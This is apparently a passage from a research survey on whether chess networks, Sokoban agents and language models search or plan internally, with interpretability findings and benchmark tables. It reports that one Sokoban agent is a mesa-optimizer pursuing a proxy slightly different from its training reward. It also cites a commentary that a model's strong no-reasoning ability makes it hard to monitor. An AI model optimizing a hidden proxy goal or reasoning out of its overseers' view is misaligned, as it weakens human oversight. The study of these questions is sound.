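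Play was also weaker in unfamiliar positions. The smallest of the three main networks was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, measured how the errors grow with the length of a combination. They used the newer Leela network from Monroe and colleagues, with one pass per move. In positions with a forced mate, they counted a success only if the network kept the mate available at every move:

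| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

In 71 percent of the puzzles this network failed, the right move was its second choice. A search that checked only the top two moves would have considered the right move in those cases, which helps explain why a small amount of search adds so much.

Leela's weakness may come from its training to imitate a tree search, since the network is never trained to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training it further on games it played against itself with no search. The best version gained only about 17 points. They trained for just 2,000 steps, so longer training might gain more, but training the network to imitate search doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

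Training on puzzles alone raised the network's puzzle score from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its playing strength by about 258 points. The best weights for solving puzzles are evidently not the best for winning games, even on the same machine. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for game results for identifying the bounded-optimal chess player.

### One model played three ways

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared direct play, a tree search run outside the model and a search that the model writes out itself. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on games in text form. Given a position, it lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names its choice.

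In direct play, the model compares moves in writing and plays the one it chooses, without examining the opponent's replies. It reached an Elo of 2923, almost the same as the 270M transformer's 2926 in the same tournament. It didn't need Stockfish's help in won positions, because the designers had moved that part of the search into the weights by including the engine's choice of move there in the training.

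In the second arrangement, a hand-written program runs an AlphaZero-style tree search around the model. The model supplies the move estimates and also works out the position after each move, so the search needs no separate chess program to apply the rules. The gain from each additional unit of search soon shrinks:

| Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Elo | Gain per 100 extra simulations |
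|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct play) | | 2923 | |
| 100 | 40 | 2988 | 65 |
| 250 | 114 | 3088 | 67 |
| 500 | 187 | 3131 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 378 | 3157 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 729 | 3209 | 5 |

Each doubling from 100 to 2,000 simulations added about 50 rating points on average. Schultz and colleagues warn that the absolute ratings are unreliable because they come from a scale for fast games, which a player that takes twelve minutes per move couldn't play. The differences between the rows are more informative.

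In the third arrangement, the model was trained further on search trees written out as text. The prompt specifies how many moves to try at each position and how far ahead to look. Without any help from outside code, the model then writes the candidate moves, the resulting positions and their values, works back through the tree, and names a move. When tested on 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time.

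In one example, the model first ranked a queen move to d6 highest. It then looked one step further along its three top-ranked lines and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Playing strength rose as the model wrote larger trees. The gain per token can't be compared directly with the gain per simulation, because Schultz and colleagues plot strength against the number of tokens written and stopped these games early once one side had a decisive advantage. The search sizes also differ, since the largest written search tried four moves at each of two levels, or 20 positions beyond the current one, whereas the smallest outer search ran 100 simulations.

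Both kinds of search improved on direct play, but the experiment doesn't show which uses a fixed amount of computation better. It does show that a model that can write down its intermediate results can search usefully without an outer program, if its training includes examples of such searches.

### A better network or a longer search

Small networks seem to gain the most from search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with only 6.3 million weights for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The final network, with its weights fixed, played at five levels of search:

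| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first thousand searches raised the rating by 1,267 points, compared with 234 for the first thousand simulations with Schultz and colleagues' much larger model. Part of the difference arises because direct play with the larger model already includes comparing moves, and because the two rating scales differ. Even so, the difference fits Jones's finding that search and training can replace each other, since a weak network leaves more mistakes for search to correct.

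Braun's network completes 100,000 searches in an estimated five seconds or less, while the larger model needs about 40 seconds for 100. When time is short, a fast network that examines many positions may therefore beat a slower one that examines few. Stockfish is the extreme case. With two seconds per move, it finished 265 points above Schultz and colleagues' model, which had twelve minutes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which uses a larger network and searches fewer positions. But Leela has also won tournaments ahead of Stockfish, so neither balance of network size and search is best under all conditions.

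A better network design can also replace run-time computation. The newer Leela network is rated 2374 with 7.6 billion operations per move, while the 270M transformer uses 427 billion and is rated 2299. Evaluating every legal move with the newer network raises its rating to 2466 but takes 20 times as many operations. Monroe and colleagues found that the newer network was 278 points stronger than an older Leela network of about the same size when each used one pass per move. Inside the full engine, it was still over 100 points stronger, so search made up for only part of the older network's weakness.

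*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) describes a system that combines search and training in another way. At each step, it uses a network's internal representation of positions to choose the three most promising lines and discards the rest. Its rating rose from 2115 when it looked two moves ahead to 2593 at six, with smaller gains at greater depths. Because it discards lines early, it can miss a good one that starts with an unpromising move.

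*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) instead repeatedly trains a language model on the results of search. The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, although one round lowered it by 105 points. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so the change in any one round is uncertain, but the 915-point overall gain is too large to be chance. The model is still weaker than Leela.

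The best amount of search can also change from one move to the next. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains agents to choose how much tree search to do while the clock keeps running. This is Russell and Subramanian's problem with a penalty for each step, except that the agent learns when to stop instead of the designer calculating it.

### Equal strength from different programs

Ratings can show which of several programs wins at a given budget, but they depend only on the moves played, so they can't show whether a network searches inside a forward pass. A network that gains a lot from an outer search may still do some searching of its own, since a deeper outer search could improve on a shallow internal one.

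The falling success rate on longer mates is ambiguous for the same reason. A network that can calculate only a few moves ahead should do worse on longer mates, but so should one that relies on stored patterns, because longer mates involve more varied positions, which those patterns probably cover less well.

Ruoss and colleagues looked for a sign of calculation by changing the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. If the network worked through a line of play layer by layer, extra layers might let it look further ahead. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of puzzles, respectively. The plateau doesn't rule out look-ahead, because the deeper networks were also narrower and may not have been trained to use the extra layers well. Extra layers can also help a network that applies stored rules, for example by letting later layers recognize combinations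 of patterns that earlier layers found.

Sandmann and colleagues found that a Leela network can compute a winning move but play a safer one, because its learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

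## What inspection finds inside trained networks

To find out whether a network looks ahead or searches, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They mainly use probing and activation patching. In probing, a researcher trains a small model to predict something, such as a future move, from the activations. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs and copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes a lot, the output depends on information in that activation.

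The most detailed studies are of the Leela chess network, which runs through its 15 layers once, and of Sokoban-playing agents that carry activations over from one action to the next.

### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller chess network gave one of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 percent. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela failed to solve, which left about 22,500. For each, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the small network's output. Patching between the two boards should isolate whatever Leela computes that the small network doesn't.

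These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the winning side's second. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the third move is rook to h4, checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the sacrifice.

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

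The third move's square mattered most in the middle layers, and the first move's square in the late ones, so information seems to travel from h4 to g6. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight that links the third move's square to the first move's square to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together.

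Other heads link each square to the squares that one type of piece, a knight, bishop or rook, could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's square from carrying information away from that square. In 60 percent of the puzzles they tested this way, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. The network apparently computes what the piece would do once it arrived.

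A probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in the chosen puzzles, but the way the puzzles were selected favoured it. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. That was true of only 47 percent of the puzzles before filtering, and the effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Leela may look ahead much less in ordinary positions.

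Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching the fifth move's square usually had some effect on the first move. A probe found the seventh move's square more often than a probe on an untrained network did, but its accuracy was low, so seven moves seems close to the limit.

The head that links the third move to the first also links the fifth move to the first. It responds most when a piece moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the next move goes somewhere else, whether at the start of the line or later. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't. A general procedure for looking ahead would probably use the same component at several points in a line. But a stored rule about sacrifices could have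 the same effect, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Several lines at once

Search requires considering alternatives, so looking ahead along one line isn't enough. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 chess puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the activations at the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

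This shows that later moves in both lines affect the output, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the network compares the lines. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others, even if the network scores each move independently.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* supports this picture of separate scoring. The researchers trained simpler stand-ins for the layers of a newer Leela network. These stand-ins are made of features that people can often interpret, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, the researchers listed the 100 features that affected it most. On average, 7 percent of the features on either list appeared on both. The figure was 1.6 percent when the network clearly favoured one move and 8.4 percent when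 the choice was close. In the clear cases, switching off a feature changed later features on the same list by 67 percent on average, but those on the other list by less than 2 percent.

Leela therefore seems to process its candidate moves in parallel and compare their scores at the end. That alone isn't search, but the scores depend partly on what happens after each move. Whether Leela searches depends on whether the scores measure how good those consequences are.

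One position suggests that they do so only loosely. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture on g7. White also has a pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. The table shows the probability of each move, in percent, before and after the researchers removed that pawn from the board or switched off the feature that detects it:

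| Move | Original position | No pawn on g2 | Pawn feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The network represented the facts it needed to find the mate. Other features registered that White's bishop supported the queen on h7 and that Black's rook didn't defend the square, and interfering with them made the mating move less likely. A program that examined the position after each move would find the mate with or without a pawn on g2, but here the pawn caused the network to give too much weight to defence.

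Sandmann and colleagues looked for similar cases in the older network by reading off a move after each layer. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output didn't, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the puzzles it failed. A probe could find the third move in up to 79 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the solved ones. When the researchers shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed.

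Leela has a second output, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose. In 97 percent of the failed puzzles, it predicted a better result after the correct move. A program that compared the two moves by this measure would have rejected Leela's choice almost every time, so the single pass evidently doesn't make that comparison reliably.

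The training objective did not call for the safer move either. On the failed puzzles, the tree search that produces Leela's training data devoted an average of 93 percent of its visits to the correct move. Leela is probably best described as looking ahead along a few lines in parallel, with learned heuristics that can outweigh the result. It falls short of search in the cases where we can check what the scores measure.

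### Agents that gain from waiting

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained agents on it in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the agents learned from rewards alone, with no search program and no built-in model of what each action would do.

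The agent that later studies examined applies its three layers three times before each action, which gives it nine layers of serial computation per action. It keeps its activations from one action to the next, so it can continue a calculation over many actions.

Guez and colleagues also varied the machine. An agent with nine different layers, each applied once, learned more slowly at first than an agent with three layers applied three times, but it eventually solved 94 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 percent. Both agents had memory from one action to the next. Reusing layers was therefore not essential, and the extra weights seem to have helped. Deep networks without memory did worse than the best recurrent agents.

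In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and gave it extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly without carrying out its actions. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The gain was greatest on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it lacked that time, which often blocked the other boxes.

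The agent also gains thinking time by walking in circles. Early in a level, it sometimes does this without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early circles. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk in a circle and made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same route as in the original run for 30 steps or more.

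The number of layers per action is fixed, but the agent has learned to get more computation by taking extra actions. The time limit therefore depends partly on the environment. In a game with a strict move limit, the same network might do better to act at once.

### Plans in the activations

Extra time could help an agent even if it doesn't plan, so testing for planning requires looking at what changes inside the agent while it waits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation while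 the agent stood still.

The arrows formed several routes at a time, some growing forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Sometimes a short route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

To test whether these routes control what the agent does, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the goal. They then altered the activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of the same size. They got it to push a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

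In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The agent's three layers have 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. They classed 59 of these channels as path channels. In a path channel for "right", for example, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from that square.

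They tested this by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 58 percent. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by about 10 percent, compared with 41 percent for a random 37 of the path channels.

A plan begins as short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then copy each segment's activation to the next square in the same direction. Other kernels extend the path around a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the path continues straight where it can. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path from extending through them.

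The same kernels also let the network back out of a dead end. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn. It went up, turned at a wall, and ran into another wall. The negative activation there spread back along the path and weakened it until the other branch at the junction could grow. That branch met the path coming from the box and completed the plan. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the path didn't retreat, and the network's plan went through the wall.

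If two paths lead from the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. Removing the weights that cause this suppression left both paths active. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting weights, so this procedure isn't an accident of one training run.

The network grows paths one square at a time, all over the board at once. This makes sense because each layer can pass information only to neighbouring squares. The method is quite unlike the tree search that chess programs use, but it resembles the path-merging in transformers trained on graphs. Someone looking only for a textbook search could miss either method.

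### Where the plans fade

The agent trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. To test it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced its final layers, which accept only 10 by 10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next action from the activations. The agent could then solve a simple zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares, but it failed at 16 by 16 no matter how many thinking steps it had.

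On a 40-by-40 board, the activations in the path channels faded as the plan grew, so the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. More time doesn't help if the far end of the plan disappears as fast as the network can extend it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the weights that update and maintain the stored activations by 1.2. The agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and a harder level with a dead end at sizes up to 40 by 40. On still larger boards the plans faded again, and multiplying the weights by more could trap the plan in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

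A machine that can loop therefore doesn't automatically run a search of unlimited length. This machine's looping part could run indefinitely, but its weights limited how far a plan could reach. The slightly larger weights are a better program for large boards on the same machine. Training on small boards wouldn't have selected them, because plans there rarely need to reach that far.

### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

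In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. They saw it change its plan, but they couldn't find several plans represented at once or any record of each plan's value. The benefit of extra thinking time also had no clear relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on the same level.

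The later study found several features that the earlier one had not, including rival paths that exist at the same time. The network chooses between these paths by the strength of their activations. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that activation strength acts as a measure of value, and they call the agent a mesa-optimizer. The earlier conclusion rested on a failure to find competing plans, so the later finding should count for more.

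The training reward favours short solutions by subtracting 0.1 points per step, but the activations contain no such penalty. The network normally chooses short paths because all paths grow at the same rate and the shortest connects first. The researchers demonstrated this by starting the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer path had three squares left instead, the network chose the shorter one.

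This is internal search by the definition used here, because the network generates several options at run time and picks one by a number it computes for each. That number measures how well a path has connected, with some bias towards straight lines and certain directions. It measures how much reward the path will bring only indirectly. The agent therefore searches for something slightly different from what its training rewarded, though its behaviour on ordinary levels hardly shows it. This is a small and harmless example of the problem that made safety researchers interested in mesa-optimizers.

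A stricter definition would require the network to predict the outcome of each complete plan before choosing. The Sokoban agent probably fails that test because it discards most paths before they are complete. Many hand-written search programs also fail it because they abandon unpromising lines early.

### Optimization by layers and by written steps

Networks can also optimize something other than a plan of action. Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and the network has to estimate the multiplier w. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

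w ← w + 0.1 × Σ x(y − wx)

The sum is over the examples, where x is the input and y is the output. The guess starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving its distance from the true value of 2 at each step. After seven steps it is 1.984. If each layer performs one correction, the number of layers limits how close the guess can get.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) found that the error of a seven-layer transformer closely tracks that of seven steps of an explicit optimization algorithm. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang et al., 2025) found that a transformer can carry out more gradient steps than its layers alone allow if it writes out its intermediate estimates.

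The link between machine and program is unusually direct here, but a network whose error matches an algorithm's doesn't necessarily use that algorithm. In the example with one multiplier, a program that can divide computes the exact answer, Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2, without repeated correction. The best program therefore depends on which operations a layer can perform as well as on the number of layers.

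Gradient descent also fits the definition of search poorly. It uses a measure of how good a guess is, but it improves one guess instead of choosing among several. Hubinger and colleagues' broader idea of an optimizer may cover it. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that it optimizes, but point out that fitting a line to examples isn't agentic behaviour. Finding a network that runs gradient descent inside its layers gives us little reason to expect one that compares plans of action.

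### Evidence for collections of rules

Other networks perform well without any general algorithm that anyone has found. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that neural networks can do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of a procedure that works for all numbers. If training produces a collection of heuristics even for arithmetic, which has short, exact algorithms, a network that plays chess well could easily be using one too.

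Networks trained only on lists of Othello moves are sometimes cited as evidence of look-ahead because they learn to track the board. Jenner and colleagues note that tracking the board is a separate question from look-ahead. A network can represent the current position accurately and still choose its move by stored rules.

Leela itself contains plenty of evidence for heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues extracted its top-ranked move at each layer in one mate-in-two puzzle. The move was a greedy capture in the early layers, a forcing check at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these lost, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. Across many games, a player that used the move from layer 10 had a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the whole network. Some of that gap may arise because the output stage was trained to read only the last layer, but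 the middle layers clearly don't hold a finished answer that the later ones only refine.

Language models show a similar mixture. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined how models in the Qwen-3 family, with up to 14 billion weights, prepare for a word they will write later. Larger models planned more, and models learned to plan sooner on common tasks. But their planning abilities were piecemeal, because they didn't use the same internal mechanism for every task. In successful cases, features for the planned word often activated other features that worked backward from it.

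These findings suggest that a network can combine search with heuristics. Even in the Sokoban agent, which has the clearest search, the preference for going straight is a rule of thumb stored in the weights. Leela's heads for sacrifices and checkmates may be rules for choosing which future moves to consider.

### How far the comparison goes

Leela, the fixed-depth chess network, seems to look ahead, while the recurrent Sokoban agent seems to search. This is what one would expect if the machine determined whether a network searches, but the two also differ in training, size and task. Leela learned to imitate the results of a tree search, while the Sokoban agent learned from rewards. Leela has about 85 times as many weights. A chess opponent's replies can spoil a plan, whereas in Sokoban nothing moves unless the player moves it and the targets are visible from the start, which makes it much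 easier to build a plan from both ends.

Researchers read much of the Sokoban agent's procedure directly from its weights, but they studied Leela mostly by changing activations and watching the output. Leela could have a mechanism for comparing lines of play that is harder to find with this method.

Sokoban allows a closer comparison because researchers have trained different machines on it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network with a fixed number of layers and no memory between actions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found, in a ResNet's activations, a plan that affects its actions. A network can therefore form a plan without a loop.

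Waiting can't improve the ResNet's plan, though, because the same board always produces the same activations. The ResNet has to rebuild the whole plan before every action, within the same number of layers, whereas the recurrent agent can start with a poor plan and repair it over several steps. In Sokoban, the machine seems to affect how far a plan can develop more than whether the network forms one. The ResNet results don't establish whether the network compares alternative plans, so they leave open whether a fixed-depth network trained on this game would search or only look ahead.

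## Language models with and without written reasoning

The Sokoban experiments varied the machine, but each machine had its own weights. Large language models allow a closer comparison, because a developer can keep the same weights and switch off written reasoning, so that the model has to answer straight away.

### Answering straight away

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how hard a problem a model can solve without reasoning. The method comes from the evaluator METR and measures difficulty by how many minutes a person would need. The model answers every problem at once, and the researcher fits a curve for the chance of success on a problem that takes t minutes. A simple form of the curve is

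p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as problems get longer. Greenblatt used easy mathematics problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long the median entrant in the AIME, an American high-school competition, would take to solve them; no people were timed. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable, but if they are all too high or too low, every horizon is too.

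The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the same kind of measurement on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's horizon without reasoning on competition problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If b is 1 for both models, the chance of solving a ten-minute problem without reasoning rose from 26 percent for Sol to 76 percent for Astra.

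The Institute warned that the figure might be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* also treats the jump as surprising. Horizons had been growing from one OpenAI model to the next, and the commentary says Astra's general abilities would have suggested a horizon of five to nine minutes.

How many minutes a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps a network carries out in sequence. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives 500,500 in three operations. A model with the formula stored in its weights needs only those three. Astra's longer horizon could therefore mean that its weights store more methods, that it computes for longer within a pass, or both. Stored methods can help much less on star graphs, where GPT-5.4 got no further than seven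 steps.

With reasoning switched on, Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Without reasoning, it gets only about half of the half-hour competition problems right, though they are much easier. The two tests use different problems, so we can't express the gap as a ratio of times.

### The same weights with reasoning on

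Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, on 12 tasks. Two of the tasks need many small steps:

- In Parity, the model reads a list of digits and decides whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times.
- In Cycle, it reads a shuffled list of directed edges, which form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and decides whether two given nodes are on the same loop.

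Without reasoning, the models did little better than guess on either task. Reasoning also brought substantial gains on most of the other tasks.

Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of what transformers can compute in one pass. That is plausible for Cycle, which is a form of graph reachability. It can't be the whole explanation for Parity, because shallow circuits with majority gates can count a digit and check whether the total is even. Suitable weights may exist that training didn't find, as with the star graphs.

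More written reasoning doesn't always help. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of asking models to think step by step. Models that don't normally reason improved modestly on average, though their answers became more variable. Models that already reason gained very little and took 20 to 80 percent longer. Since these models reason with or without the request, the result shows the value of a little extra reasoning and doesn't conflict with the large losses from switching reasoning off.

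### How far ahead a model plans while reasoning

A model that reasons in text might work out the whole solution first and then write it down, or it might work out each step only as it writes. To distinguish these possibilities, Xu, Yu and colleagues built a probe called Tele-Lens. It takes the activations H at one token and one layer and predicts something that comes later:

P = softmax( GeLU( (H + E) A ) B L )

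A and B are small trained matrices that compress the activations and then expand them. GeLU is a standard nonlinear function, and E encodes how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. L is the language model's output matrix, which converts activations into a score for every possible token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The researchers trained separate probes to predict each of the next eight tokens, the final answer, and the total length of the reasoning.

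They applied the probes to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller model with 7 billion weights, which they had trained on these 12 tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote about a tenth as much as Qwen3-32B and its reasoning was steadier, so they treat it as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

On Parity, the reasoning text goes through the digits and keeps a count. With one digit still to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the last digit, that probability rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On Cycle, the probe could read the answer only once the text had traced a complete path or loop. Across the tasks that need many steps, the probe could read the answer reliably only in the last one or two steps of reasoning.

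The probe's predictions of the next few tokens were similarly limited in range. For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Only the second of those tokens requires looking ahead, because the last layer's function is to predict the first. The probe also predicted well further ahead on Parity and Cycle, but the text for these tasks follows a regular pattern, and predicting its next line doesn't require a plan for solving the problem.

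The probes for length show how easy it is to mistake such a pattern for a plan. At the start of the reasoning, they could predict its total length on Parity, where longer lists lead to longer reasoning, so a model only has to represent the length of the list. They did badly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two nodes are, which a model can't determine without tracing the path.

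The result was different for general-knowledge questions. The probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, but these predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers with reasoning switched off. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe them as a vague sense of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because Tele-Lens reads one token and one layer at a time, and a plan could be spread over several. The Parity result is still striking, because with one digit left the model needs only one more look-up to know the answer, and a forward pass has plenty of layers for that. Perhaps the model doesn't do the look-up early because it can write down the next step and gains nothing by finishing sooner. Its short horizon during reasoning may therefore reflect what is worth computing rather than the most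 it can compute. The no-reasoning tests measure something closer to that maximum.

### Choosing when to reason

The early guesses can save time. Xu, Yu and colleagues let a model write five tokens of reasoning and then measured how spread out the probe's probabilities were, from 0 (one answer has all the probability) to 1 (all 20 possible answer tokens are equally likely). If the value fell below a threshold at any of the five tokens, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer immediately.

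With a threshold of 0.1, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 percent of commonsense questions and 12.4 percent of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but never on Parity. Across all 12 tasks, it skipped reasoning on 2.8 percent of questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, it skipped reasoning on 6.2 percent of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.37 points.

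This real system works like the table with search as a fallback in the earlier worked example. The model uses a stored answer when it has a reliable one and runs the longer computation otherwise. Even for a model that can reason in text, long reasoning isn't the best policy for every question. But the savings are small here, and the probe works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

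### When written reasoning is search

The parity task shows why a gain from extra steps isn't evidence of search. Writing out a single running count lets the model do a task on which it could otherwise only guess, but the model never considers an alternative. The text supplies serial depth and memory, which a program can use without comparing options.

Another of the 12 tasks comes much closer to search. The model has to find the largest total it can get by picking numbers from a list. In the usual version, it may not pick two neighbours. Let x_i be the i-th number and B_i the best total from the first i numbers. Then

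B_i = max( B_{i−1}, B_{i−2} + x_i )

For the list 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best totals are 3, 3, 8, 13 and 15. At the fourth number, the program can skip the 10 and keep a total of 8, or take it and get 3 + 10 = 13. At the fifth, it can keep 13 or take the 7 and get 8 + 7 = 15, so it drops the 10. A model that writes out these comparisons is searching by the definition used here, because it generates options at run time and chooses between them by a number that measures their quality. But this text would look much like the text for Parity, since both go through the list once and never backtrack.

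Written reasoning can therefore be search or a fixed calculation, depending on the problem and on what the model has learned. In some cases we know it is search because the model was trained to write one. Schultz and colleagues trained a chess model on written search trees, and Saparov and colleagues trained networks to write a depth-first search. For general reasoning models the evidence is less direct. OpenAI says its models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Trying several strategies and rejecting the bad ones would be search, but we can't tell from this general description how often the models do this or how systematically.

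There is some evidence that a few points in the text matter much more than the rest. Xu, Yu and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct from its average uncertainty, first over all its reasoning tokens (typically more than 7,000) and then over only the 100 most uncertain. The second method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the first. The improvement didn't hold everywhere, and on one set of mathematics problems a version of the second method did much worse. Uncertain tokens could be places where the model chooses between approaches, but they could also be places where it does arithmetic that it often gets wrong, so the measurement doesn't establish that there are branches in the reasoning.

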